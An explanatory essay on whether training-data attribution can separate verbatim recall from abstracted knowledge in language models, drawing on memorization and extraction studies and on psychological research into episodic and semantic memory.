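# Can training-data attribution tell verbatim recall apart from abstracted knowledge in language models?

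## The question and the background it needs

Training-data attribution is a family of methods that score each text a language model was trained on by how much it contributed to a given output or behaviour. A language model is a program that learns to generate text from a very large collection of documents, such as web pages, books, papers and computer code. Engineers want attribution scores so that they can trace a fault to the data that caused it. Authors and publishers are interested too, because the scores could become a basis for credit or payment.

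How meaningful such a score is depends on what the model did with the text. In verbatim recall, a model reproduces a particular training text word for word, or nearly so, because it was trained on that text. Abstracted knowledge is knowledge that the model can express in new words and apply to new cases, and that isn't tied to the wording of any one training text. Naming a single source document looks reasonable for recall, but it is much less clear that abstracted knowledge has one.

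Suppose first that a model continues a novel word for word for 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how likely models were to do this when given the preceding 50 tokens of a book. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the probabilities were very high throughout *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The obvious source of such a continuation is the passage itself, or one of its copies, in the training data.

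Suppose a model answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Thousands of sentences in its training data may contain this fact. Most people similarly know many capitals but remember learning almost none of them. Memory researchers use the term "semanticization" for the process by which memories of particular episodes lose their context and become general knowledge.

Finally, a model gives "the boy hurt himself" a higher probability than "the boy hurt herself". It is hard even to say what kind of training sentence to look for in this case. Other sentences with "himself" are good candidates. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which uses both the Warsaw fact and this pair of sentences, also counts "the boy hurt his knee" as partial support, even though it has no reflexive pronoun.

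### How training turns text into a model

Training begins by cutting every document into tokens. The model receives the tokens of a document up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Poland is", a half-trained model might give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.01. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually came next in the document, and equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01, about 0.7 at 0.5, and zero at 1.

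The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and Sindlinger and colleagues compare the sentences in each pair by this sum. "The boy hurt himself" and "the boy hurt herself" are identical up to the last word, so the comparison depends on that word.

The parameters of a model are the numbers that determine which probabilities it assigns; a mid-sized model has tens of billions of them. For a given text, the gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone increased slightly. Training uses the gradient to move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of texts, then repeats this with the next batch. A sentence about Warsaw and a recipe for soup adjust the same parameters. Training leaves only the final values, with no record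 of which text changed which parameter, so attribution has to work by inference.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, is next-token prediction on general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller, chosen set of texts, such as good answers to users' requests. A model can learn a fact at either stage, so deleting the fact from the fine-tuning set doesn't remove what the model already learned in pretraining. This complicates several of the experiments on facts.

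### The removal effect

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines training-data attribution in the usual way, as estimating how removing or reweighting a training example would change a model's output. This definition relies on a familiar test of causation, in which a text made no difference if the model would have behaved the same way without it.

The removal effect of a text is the change in the model's behaviour when its developers retrain it without that text. Write *D* for the training collection, *z* for the text, *θ(D)* for the parameters that come out of training on *D*, and *m* for some measurement of behaviour, such as the log-probability of "Warsaw" after "The capital of Poland is". Then

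$$\text{removal effect of } z \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[m(\theta(D))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[m(\theta(D \setminus z))\big]$$

where *D \ z* is the collection without *z*, and the symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over many training runs. A positive value means that the text raised the measurement. If, to invent some numbers, "Warsaw" gets an average log-probability of −0.1 with the text and −0.4 without it, the removal effect is 0.3. For a single text the quantity also goes by the name leave-one-out effect, and the same formula covers a group of texts if *z* stands for the group. Some papers measure the loss instead, which falls as the model improves, and reverse the subtraction so that a positive number still means support.

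The average is needed because training involves chance. The parameters start from random values and the texts arrive in random order, so retraining on the same data can give a different model, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Fixing the starting values and the order does not remove all the variation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated one stretch of pretraining from the same saved model with the same texts in the same order, and the results still varied. They attributed this to noise from spreading the work over many processors. A difference between one model trained with a text and one trained without it may therefore have nothing to do with the text.

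Whether a text counts as a cause also depends on the choice of *m*. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that states the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. Suppose that without a certain text it would have answered "3,475,000 meters". The probability of the original wording would have changed, perhaps a great deal, but the content of the answer would not. If it had instead answered "at least 3,000 kilometers", the content would have changed too. The text therefore counts as a cause in both cases if *m* measures wording, but only in the second if *m* measures content.

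Computing removal effects text by text is infeasible for a large model. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 47 days for pretraining and the two short stages that followed it, mostly on 1,024 H100 processors. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier model of the same size, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, had a training collection of 3.2 billion documents. Retraining once without each of those documents, at 47 days a run on one such cluster, would take roughly 400 million years. Repeating runs to average out chance differences would take longer still, as would removing individual sentences, which the original question was about, instead of whole documents.

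Retraining is feasible for small models, but it still takes many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of only 50 examples from GPT2-small's training set, a small one of 1,024 sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full set and 50 models each missing a different example, for a total of 2,550 runs.

Researchers reduce the computation in two main ways. Some retrain without a whole group of texts at once, which takes few runs but measures only the group's combined effect. Others skip retraining and estimate the effect of removing a text, most often with an influence function, a formula that uses gradients and the curvature of the loss.

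### Containing, stating and causing

People who ask where an output came from may want to know whether a training text contains the output, whether a training text states the knowledge that the output expresses, or whether a training text caused the model to have that knowledge. These questions are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses "attribution" for all three. Worledge and colleagues make the main distinction, between corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution compares the output with a source, by exact match, by paraphrase or by checking whether the output follows from the source. It doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence from a different model. Contributive attribution concerns what the model would have done without the source, so its results can change from one model to the next.

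A model might output "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". The training sentence "Nobody on the team could say whether Warsaw is the capital of Poland" contains this output in full but does not state it as fact. "Poland's government sits in Warsaw, its capital" states the fact, but a search for the exact words would miss it. "The night train from Warsaw crosses half of Poland" has both names but neither contains the output nor states the fact. Sentences like this last one are a problem in practice because the easiest way to find texts that state a fact is to search for both names together. Nadkarni and colleagues checked the documents that such a search returned and found that most were broadly relevant, but only a fraction could be used to answer the question.

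OLMoTrace, a system that Liu and colleagues built, can search 4.6 trillion tokens of training text for exact matches to parts of a model's response in about four and a half seconds. They rightly warn that users should not treat the matching documents as causes of the response, or even as evidence for it.

A training text may contain the output and state the fact yet have little causal effect on the model's answer, or it may affect the answer without doing either. If thousands of sentences state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, deleting one of them will probably leave the answer unchanged, so that sentence's removal effect may be close to zero. A text can also help without stating anything about the capital of Poland. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced the attribution method of that name, suggests two ways this could happen. A model could combine "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza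 is a city in Egypt" to say which country has the largest pyramid. Or it could learn a pattern from a sentence about Bulgarians and use it to answer that a person from Korea is Korean. In the same way, "The capital of Hungary is Budapest" could help a model complete a sentence about Poland.

Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported particular facts from the training data, retrained, and had the models choose the right capital from a list of candidates. The model trained on the full data got the Czech Republic's capital wrong, but the model trained without the Warsaw material ranked "Prague" first. They attribute the change to "Warsaw" no longer being a strong rival in questions about other countries. If so, texts about Warsaw had helped cause a mistake about the Czech Republic, even though they may never have mentioned it.

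An experiment in *TRAK* gives the most direct evidence that the texts stating a fact can differ from the texts that cause a model to know it. The experiment used a benchmark from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022), which posed the problem of fact tracing, or finding the training examples that taught a model a given factual assertion. The benchmark counts a method as successful if it ranks the texts that state the fact near the top, which assumes that the model learned the fact from them. *TRAK* tested this assumption on 50 questions that a small fine-tuned model answered correctly. Removing the texts that state the facts and repeating the fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 12%, while removing the texts that TRAK's own method scored as most important lowered it by 34%.

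Some of that gap may be an artefact. The benchmark's labels contain errors, so a few texts that state the facts probably stayed in, and the experiment did not change the model's pretraining. The *TRAK* researchers doubt that labelling errors alone could explain so large a difference, and that explanation would be odd, since their method found the texts that mattered without using the labels. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result. A model still got many facts right in Persian after researchers had deleted every Persian sentence that named both the subject and the object of the fact. The answers could have come from looser mentions that remained in Persian or from what the model had learned from English.

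For the passage from the novel, the three questions mostly have the same answer. The text that contains the 50 tokens is also the one most likely to have caused the model to produce them, although removing one copy may again change little if the collection holds many. For "the boy hurt himself", the first two questions help very little. The training collection need not contain that sentence. A grammar book in it might contain the rule that a reflexive pronoun agrees with its subject, but a model could acquire the preference without being trained on any statement of the rule. Some texts must still have caused the preference, because before training the parameters are random and the model has no systematic preference for either word.

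## How human memories of events become general knowledge

For half a century, psychologists have studied how people come to know a fact, such as the capital of Poland, without remembering where they learned it.

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory. Episodic memory is memory of a particular event, including its time and place. An example is remembering the geography lesson in which a teacher pointed to Warsaw on a map. Semantic memory is general knowledge that a person holds without remembering when or where they learned it. Tulving later added that people who recall an episode feel that they are back in their own past, while people who retrieve a fact just know it.

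Coane, Umanath and colleagues (2021), in *Using the phenomenology of memory for recent events to bridge the gap*, quote Tulving as distinguishing episodic from semantic memory "primarily for the convenience of communication", without any firm belief that the brain has two separate stores. Later researchers took the separation more literally and designed tasks to measure one kind of memory without the other. Many theories assume that episodic memories can become semantic ones, a process called semanticization, but Coane and colleagues found surprisingly little behavioural evidence for it in healthy adults. Laboratory studies can't easily reproduce the way people meet a fact repeatedly over years, in different places and forms.

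### From remembering to knowing

Most of the behavioural evidence comes from the remember/know test. People answer a question, then choose "remember" if they recollect the occasion on which they learned the answer, or "know" if they are sure of the answer but recollect no such occasion.

In the best-known classroom study, *Changes in memory awareness during learning* (Conway, Gardiner and colleagues, 1997), first-year psychology students took multiple-choice exams after four lecture courses and three courses in laboratory research methods. They labelled each answer "remember", "know", "familiar" (it only felt more familiar than the alternatives) or "guess".

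Higher-performing students gave more "remember" answers than the other students after the lecture courses, and more "know" answers after the methods courses. When Conway and colleagues retested students from one of the lecture courses after a delay, the higher performers now gave more "know" answers than the others. The researchers took this as a sign that the underlying knowledge had changed from episodic to semantic.

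Herbert and Burt (2001), in *Memory awareness and schematization*, looked for the same shift in one methods course and one lecture course, and found it only in the methods course. Their result agrees with the earlier study in that the shift depended on the type of course and on how well the student was doing. But it fits poorly with the delayed retest, in which Conway and colleagues saw the shift in a lecture course. Practice is a plausible reason for the difference between courses, because a methods course makes students apply the same few procedures to many problems, while a lecturer may make a point only once. In a later study that Coane and colleagues describe, Herbert and Burt found that students who could review material in several formats were more likely to move from remembering to knowing.

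A fall in remembering and a rise in knowing may also be two separate changes. For a master's thesis, *The Role of Episodic and Semantic Memory on Exam Performance*, Elibol (2014) questioned first-year and final-year psychology students just after their final exams and again five weeks later. "Remember" answers fell in both groups, on both factual and applied questions. "Know" answers rose only among the final-year students, and only on applied questions. If knowing were simply what remains when memory of the context fades, it should have risen more widely, unless the students had forgotten many of the answers along with the context.

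Knowledge can feel just as strong after people forget the occasion on which they learned it. Coane and colleagues asked younger and older adults about details of news events from the previous 12 years. People rated their memory as equally strong for answers they "remembered" learning and answers they simply "knew", and the "know" answers were more often right. Accuracy may also help information shift from "remembered" to "known". *Fact learning* (2008) reports an experiment that taught people both correct and misleading information, in which the shift towards "just knowing" was larger for the correct information.

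All these studies rely on people's reports about their own minds, and those reports depend on the instructions. Williams and Lindsay (2019), in *Different definitions of the nonrecollection-based response option(s)*, gave 435 people a word-recognition test and varied the definition of the middle option while keeping the definition of "remember" the same. People tended to choose "remember" more often when the middle option described a feeling of familiarity than when it described just knowing. The percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a "remember" answer does not directly show whether the brain still holds a record of the episode. A change between two tests with the same instructions is harder to attribute to how the options were defined.

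A "know" answer also doesn't show whether the knowledge came from one source or many, because a learner can forget even a single source. Coane and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which people learned the definitions of obscure words and moved from remembering to knowing them. Few people meet such definitions outside the experiment, so each definition probably had one source, which the experimenters could have named long after the learner had forgotten it.

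### How the brain might make the change

Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, often erases recent memories but spares old ones. This pattern suggests that, over time, memories depend less on the hippocampus and more on the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Neuroscientists call this shift systems consolidation, but they disagree about what it involves.

*Competitive Trace Theory* describes the standard account, in which the hippocampus and neocortex both record an event from the start, but the neocortical record is at first too weak to support recall. The hippocampus strengthens that record through replay, in which its cells repeat patterns of activity from the original experience during rest and sleep. After enough replay, the neocortex can support recall without the hippocampus. This account explains how a memory is transferred, but does not require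 the memory to change. *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation* points out that the standard view assumed memories stay faithful, and cites older evidence against this from Frederic Bartlett. When Bartlett's volunteers retold the same story repeatedly, it became shorter and more stereotyped.

The theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995, explains why a brain would need two systems and why the transferred memory would change. A network that uses the same connections for everything it learns can overwrite old knowledge with new, which is called catastrophic interference. McClelland and colleagues suggested that the hippocampus avoids this by giving each event a pattern of activity that overlaps little with the others, so it can learn from a single experience, such as meeting a particular dog. The neocortex gives similar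 events similar patterns and adjusts its connections slowly, so it learns what many events share, such as what dogs generally look like, and keeps little detail from any one event. Replay mixes old experiences with new ones, which helps the neocortex learn without overwriting what it already knows.

Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch disagreed with the standard account about old memories. Their multiple trace theory holds that detailed memory of an event always needs the hippocampus, however old the event. The hippocampus keeps a trace (a lasting physical record) that works as an index to information in the neocortex. According to *The Medial Prefrontal Cortex and Fear Memory*, the theory holds that each recall creates another trace, and several traces are harder to destroy than one. Old memories could then survive partial damage to the hippocampus because people have recalled them more often,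 without any transfer to the neocortex. The later transformation hypothesis adds that a simplified version containing the gist emerges in the neocortex over time. *Nonmonotonic recruitment of ventromedial prefrontal cortex during remote memory recall* describes this version as complementing the detailed original, so a person could hold both at once.

Evidence from patients does not settle which theory is right. Spens and Burgess (2024) review it in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* and conclude that the factual content of memories becomes independent of the hippocampus, as complementary learning systems theory predicts, but that vivid, detailed recall does not, which fits multiple trace theory better. Cheng (2013) argues in *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* that some old memories that seem to have survived damage may be facts that patients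 know about their own lives and can recite without reliving anything. Cheng also cites patients with hippocampal damage who learned some associations, faces and facts very quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the neocortex can only learn slowly. People whose amnesia began in childhood can also acquire general knowledge, despite severely impaired memory for events. These cases suggest that general knowledge does not have to come from remembered episodes, although it can.

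A fading memory of a photograph could leave a vague impression of its colours and shapes, or it could leave the subject and lose the appearance. *Time-dependent memory transformation in hippocampus and neocortex is semantic in nature* (Krenz, Alink and colleagues, 2023) used brain imaging to test which happens. Fifty-two young adults viewed 60 pictures in a scanner, three times each. One group took a recognition test a day later and the other after 28 days. The test mixed the original pictures with three kinds of new ones, which resembled an original in subject, resembled one in appearance, or did neither. For a photograph of hire bicycles, the picture with the same subject showed other hire bicycles, and the one with a similar appearance showed bottled water in a supermarket.

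People recognized about 92% of the originals after one day and 76% after 28 days. They also became much more likely to mistake a new picture for an old one with the same subject. After 28 days, such pictures accounted for 53% of all false recognitions, compared with 23% for pictures that only looked similar and 24% for unrelated ones. In the scans, patterns specific to individual pictures weakened in the front part of the hippocampus, while patterns reflecting their gist grew stronger in the prefrontal and parietal neocortex. However, the rear part of the hippocampus became more involved after 28 days, and its activity was also linked to the gist. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the hippocampus is no longer involved once a memory has been transferred elsewhere.

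The participants saw each photograph in a single session, so their memory of it turned into gist without being combined with memories from other occasions. People usually learn capital cities over many occasions, and the study does not show how the brain combines those.

### Models that learn by replay

Researchers can use computer models to test whether replay is enough, at least in principle, to turn stored episodes into general knowledge. In their 2024 model, Spens and Burgess represented the hippocampus by a modern Hopfield network, which stores a pattern after one exposure and can restore it from a fragment. Given random noise, the network settles on one of its stored patterns, and the researchers used this as a stand-in for replay. They stored 10,000 images of simple scenes and trained a second network, a variational autoencoder, on the replayed images. The autoencoder compresses each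 image into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild the image from the list. The list is too short to record every pixel, so the autoencoder has to learn what the scenes have in common.

After training, the autoencoder could complete a partial image without help from the Hopfield network. The short list also held the main facts of a scene, which the researchers treat as semantic memory. Completed images drifted towards what was typical, much as human memories do. An extended version of the model saves space by storing details only where the autoencoder predicts badly, such as for an unfamiliar animal in an otherwise ordinary forest. Spens and Burgess propose that the original trace becomes unnecessary once the autoencoder can rebuild the event well enough, but they did not simulate its removal. Their simulations show that general knowledge can develop from stored episodes, but leave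 open whether the brain then discards those episodes.

Their later model, described in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026), uses language models (Mistral 7B and GPT-2) in place of the neocortex. The episodes include short narratives. The model hippocampus stores a compressed code for the gist of each narrative and the passages that are most surprising given that gist. To recall an episode, the language model receives the code and the passages in its prompt and fills in the rest. Engineers use a similar method, retrieval-augmented generation, to supply a language model with documents from an outside collection. For consolidation, Spens and Burgess repeatedly train the language model on episodes rebuilt this way. It never learns directly from the original narratives, so any distortions in the rebuilt versions can enter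 its general knowledge.

The researchers distinguish "in context" memory, which is in the prompt, from "in weights" memory, which is in the parameters. To test whether a passage in the prompt affected an answer, one can delete it and run the language model again, which takes seconds. The same test for a passage in the training data requires retraining the language model without it. The researchers' model of the brain is a hypothesis. It uses a language model to represent the neocortex, which assumes that the two are alike, so it can't also prove that they are.

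### Keeping every episode

In both of these models, replay builds general knowledge into a network before anyone asks a question. MINERVA 2, which the psychologist Douglas Hintzman described in 1986, stores only a separate trace of each experience and forms the general idea when a question arrives. The question activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the question, and their combined response is the general idea.

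A trace in MINERVA 2 is a list of features, each with the value 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the feature is absent or unknown. The question, or probe, is a list of the same kind. Write *P<sub>j</sub>* for feature *j* of the probe and *T<sub>ij</sub>* for feature *j* of trace *i*. The similarity of the probe to trace *i* is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j P_j\,T_{ij}$$

where *n<sub>i</sub>* counts the features that are non-zero in the probe, the trace or both. The trace's activation is the cube of its similarity, *A<sub>i</sub>* = *S<sub>i</sub>*³, so close matches count for far more than loose ones. The model's response, which Hintzman called the echo, has for each feature *j* the value

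$$C_j = \sum_i A_i\,T_{ij}$$

Suppose a child has heard about the capital of Poland three times. A teacher and an atlas gave the answer Warsaw, and a friend wrongly said Kraków. With 1 for Warsaw and −1 for Kraków, the three traces are:

| Occasion | Poland | Capital | Answer | Teacher | Atlas | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Atlas | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
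| Friend's remark | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The question "What is the capital of Poland?" has a 1 under "Poland" and "Capital" and a 0 everywhere else. It matches each trace on two features out of four, so every similarity is 0.5 and every activation is 0.125. The echo for the answer is 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.125, which is positive, so the child says "Warsaw".

A second child might remember only a running total that starts at 0, goes up by 1 whenever somebody says Warsaw, and goes down by 1 whenever somebody says Kraków. After the same three occasions, the total is 1. This child also answers "Warsaw", so asking for the capital would not distinguish the two children.

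A question about the source does separate them. Asking "Who said it was Warsaw?" adds a 1 under "Answer" to the probe. The traces of the lesson and the atlas now match the probe on three of four features, so each has an activation of about 0.42. The trace of the friend's remark agrees on two features and disagrees on one, so its similarity is 0.25 and its activation about 0.016. The echo therefore has 0.42 under "Teacher", 0.42 under "Atlas" and almost nothing under "Friend". No calculation could recover these sources from the running total of 1, because a child who had heard "Warsaw" once, on the radio, would have the same total.

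Hintzman showed that a store of episodes could also reproduce effects that had seemed to require a stored abstraction. In one kind of experiment, people study distorted versions of a pattern without seeing the original. Later they forget the versions they studied faster than the original. MINERVA 2 does the same when its traces lose features at random. The losses damage each studied version, but the features the versions share survive in enough traces to dominate the echo. Gist that outlasts detail is therefore weak evidence that the brain has made a separate general record.

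Patients with amnesia present a harder problem for the model. If general knowledge consists only of stored episodes, people who can hardly form memories of events should acquire hardly any knowledge, but some clearly do acquire it. A defender could reply that these patients store traces they can't consciously recall as events. Coane and colleagues describe an intermediate model, by Angela Nelson and Richard Shiffrin, in which repeated experiences add their contexts to a growing record. On this view, knowledge feels free of context because it has accumulated so many contexts that none stands out, so people can lose track of a source without the brain having deleted it.

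### What carries over to language models

The comparison with language models works best for repetition. When a model trains on thousands of sentences about Warsaw, each corrects it in much the same way, and differences in wording and context have less effect on what it finally learns about the capital. Similarly, students who reviewed material in several formats were more likely to end up just knowing it. Models also lose the source of what they learn. Training keeps no record of which text changed which parameter, so the parameters are more like the running total than like Hintzman's traces.

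Language models resemble human memory less closely when they recite text verbatim. Theories of human memory often assign memories of particular events and general knowledge to different brain systems, but a standard language model uses one set of parameters for both. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (Fontaine and Alexandre, 2025) describes a small experiment that shows how a single network can move from recalling particular examples to general knowledge. Fontaine and Alexandre used handwritten 4s and 7s to train a network in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and learning reduces the prediction errors. They then showed the network the top half of each of ten training images and had it fill in the bottom half.

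After training on 64 images, the network restored the missing halves. After training on 10,097, it still drew realistic digits but lost the details of individual images. It added a bar across the middle of some digits that originally had none, presumably because many of the 4s and 7s it had trained on had one. Fontaine and Alexandre conclude that slow learning with overlapping patterns can store only a limited number of individual examples, and that this limit supports the case for a separate hippocampus.

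Their network was tiny, with 35 units in its middle layer, and the larger training run also used a more stable variant of the learning rule, so the number of images was not the only difference between the runs. The result is best read as an effect of the amount of data relative to the size of the network. It does not imply that a model must stop reciting once it has trained on enough text. Llama 3.1 70B trained on vastly more text than one novel and could still continue *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word. Spens and Burgess also rely on the fact that the same language model can memorize particular sequences and learn general patterns. Researchers therefore have to determine separately for each output whether a language model is recalling or abstracting, because neither the kind of system nor the amount of training data settles the question.

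Human memory also changes through use. If multiple trace theory is right, people form a new trace of a lesson each time they recall it, and after some years they may be drawing more on their own retellings than on the lesson. Answering a question does not by itself change a language model's parameters. They are shaped entirely by the training data and the training procedure, and they stay fixed unless the developers train the model again.

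The largest difference between studying people and studying language models is that a model's developers can keep the whole training collection and, at least for a small model, train it again with a text left out. Nobody has a complete record of what a person has read and heard, or can raise the same person again without one geography lesson, so psychologists have to rely heavily on what people can report about their sources.

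The child's running total of 1 contains no trace of the atlas, but anyone with a diary of the three occasions can work out what the atlas contributed. Without the atlas, the total would have been 0 and the child would have had no preference between Warsaw and Kraków. With Hintzman's traces, deleting the atlas also brings the echo for the answer to 0. The atlas therefore has a removal effect in both children, although only the child who stores separate traces could name it as a source.

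## When reproducing a text shows that it was memorized

When a language model continues a text exactly, the match is evidence of verbatim recall only if the model would probably not have produced the same words by predicting from general patterns. For example, a model that has learned to count can continue "Problem 1, Problem 2, Problem 3" without having memorized any particular list. Researchers often infer from an exact match that the text was in the training data, but the match alone does not establish this.

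### The standard test

Extraction means prompting a model to reproduce training text it has memorized. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the first paper on extraction from large language models in 2021, and the test that most researchers now use is based on their later work. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a continuation, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it generates the continuation exactly. Carlini and colleagues tried prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and required the next 50 tokens to match. Many later studies use a 50-token prefix. Developers often report extraction rates when they release new models.

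The test normally uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token with the highest probability. This gives one fixed answer per prefix, and it can miss a text that the model has almost entirely memorized. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the language model Pythia 12B. Given a 50-token prefix from a training text, the model reproduced the next 36 tokens. The correct 37th token had only the second-highest probability, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the output diverged from the text. If the model had output the correct token there, it would have got all the rest right.

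A probabilistic version of the test avoids this problem by calculating how likely the model is to produce the whole continuation. Write *x* for the prefix and *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>ℓ</sub>* for the tokens of the continuation. Then

$$q(y \mid x) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the next correct token, given the prefix and all the correct tokens before it. The tester can get these probabilities by feeding the model the true text, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. The product shrinks quickly with length. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of about 0.6, and at 0.9 each the joint probability is about 0.005.

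In the Pythia example, Hayes and colleagues also let the model pick each token at random from the 40 most probable ones, in proportion to their probabilities. The full continuation then had a probability of 16.2%. If a continuation has probability *q*, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With *q* = 0.162, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of success. Greedy decoding would never produce this text, however often somebody asked.

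Neither version of the test establishes how high a probability has to be to count as evidence of memorization. Researchers mostly relied on the length of the reproduced text, assuming that a model was very unlikely to get so many tokens right unless it had trained on them.

### Completing deleted text

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by retraining. The team, which is not the one that built OLMoTrace, pretrained models of several sizes on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred in the training data, then trained a new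 model of the same size from scratch on what was left.

The new model still completed 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. Liu and colleagues therefore tried stricter rules, under which they also deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter run of tokens with a memorized sequence. The results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model were:

| Shared run that led to deletion | Training tokens kept | Deleted sequences still completed |
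|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

After exact copies were deleted from the training data, the sequences that the model could still reproduce were often famous texts or boilerplate. One came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which remained in the data in slightly different forms, including one with a missing comma. Others came from websites that repeat the same paragraph on thousands of pages and change only a surname or a book title. Under the strictest deletion rule, most of the sequences it could still reproduce were patterns that a model could continue without having seen them, such as the ten times table or an alphabetical index.

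Liu and colleagues found near matches in the training data for all six surviving sequences. Their standard for a near match was loose, allowing almost 20 token edits in a sequence of 50. They also found no sign that the models had completed any text through creative generalization.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment as one of ten in a single pretraining run. They took 1,000 sequences that an existing 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could complete and removed every exact occurrence from the training data. A new model of the same design, trained on 210 billion tokens, completed 74.4% of the removed sequences. Many of the memorized texts in that collection were software licences and other boilerplate. Programmers copy licences into many files with a different year or name, so near-copies may explain why the figure is much higher than 40%. They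 repeated only the exact deletion, so their experiment doesn't show how many sequences the model would still have completed under a stricter deletion rule.

Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which no training text contained the target intact. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, and fine-tuned existing models on the copies. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, choosing different positions in each copy. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete one of the original texts exactly, having combined the tokens left intact in different copies.

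A model can complete a text exactly without having trained on an exact copy. Whether this makes extraction poor evidence of memorization depends on what counts as the same text. If a model recites the official version of the Sixth Amendment after training on a copy that was missing a comma, it seems natural to say that it memorized the amendment. Saying this of the ten times table seems much less natural, because a model can continue the table by following a rule.

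### Comparing with text the model never saw

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) counts a passage as part of the training data if the data contain the passage or a near-duplicate. Researchers decide in advance how many differences to allow. Under this definition, a model that recites the Sixth Amendment after Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies of it is still reciting something it was trained on. Cooper and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues treated such passages as unseen. The objection is strongest against the 40% figure and weaker against the 1.1% that survived the strictest deletion, where much of the text was predictable.

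For predictable text, Cooper and colleagues run the same test on comparable texts that the model never saw, to measure what prediction alone achieves. To show why this comparison is necessary, they ran a deliberately absurd extraction test in which they gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct a passage and told it to repeat the passage exactly. The model succeeded for 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and for 70.6% of 3,000 passages from entries newer than that data, because it was only copying from the prompt. Without the second result, the first could be mistaken for evidence of memorization.

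Cooper and colleagues tested a method, proposed by other researchers, that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. They found a 14-token string that made Llama 2 13B likely to produce a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and a 22-token string for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. They had to change the method's criterion for success to get reliable results, but they applied the same criterion to both sentences. Because the method also counts a sentence the model couldn't have memorized, it can't establish that Llama 2 memorized Gretzky's line, though the model may well have.

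To decide whether a particular score is high enough, they use a conformal test, which ranks a passage among comparable unseen ones. The researchers first choose the model, the prompts and the way of scoring, such as the probability of a 50-token continuation. They then collect *N* control passages that the model never saw, from the same kind of source and in the same format and length as the passage they want to test. They score all of them in the same way. If *s* is the passage and *W*<sub>1</sub>, …, *W<sub>N</sub>* are the controls, its conformal p-value is

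$$\hat{p}(s) \;=\; \frac{1 + \#\{\,i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\,\}}{N + 1}$$

where # stands for the number of controls that meet the condition.

Suppose there are 19 controls, of which the highest-scoring has a probability of 0.008, the next has 0.001, and the rest are lower. A passage with a probability of 0.02 scores higher than all the controls, so its p-value is (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05. A passage with a probability of 0.005 scores lower than one control, so its p-value is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10.

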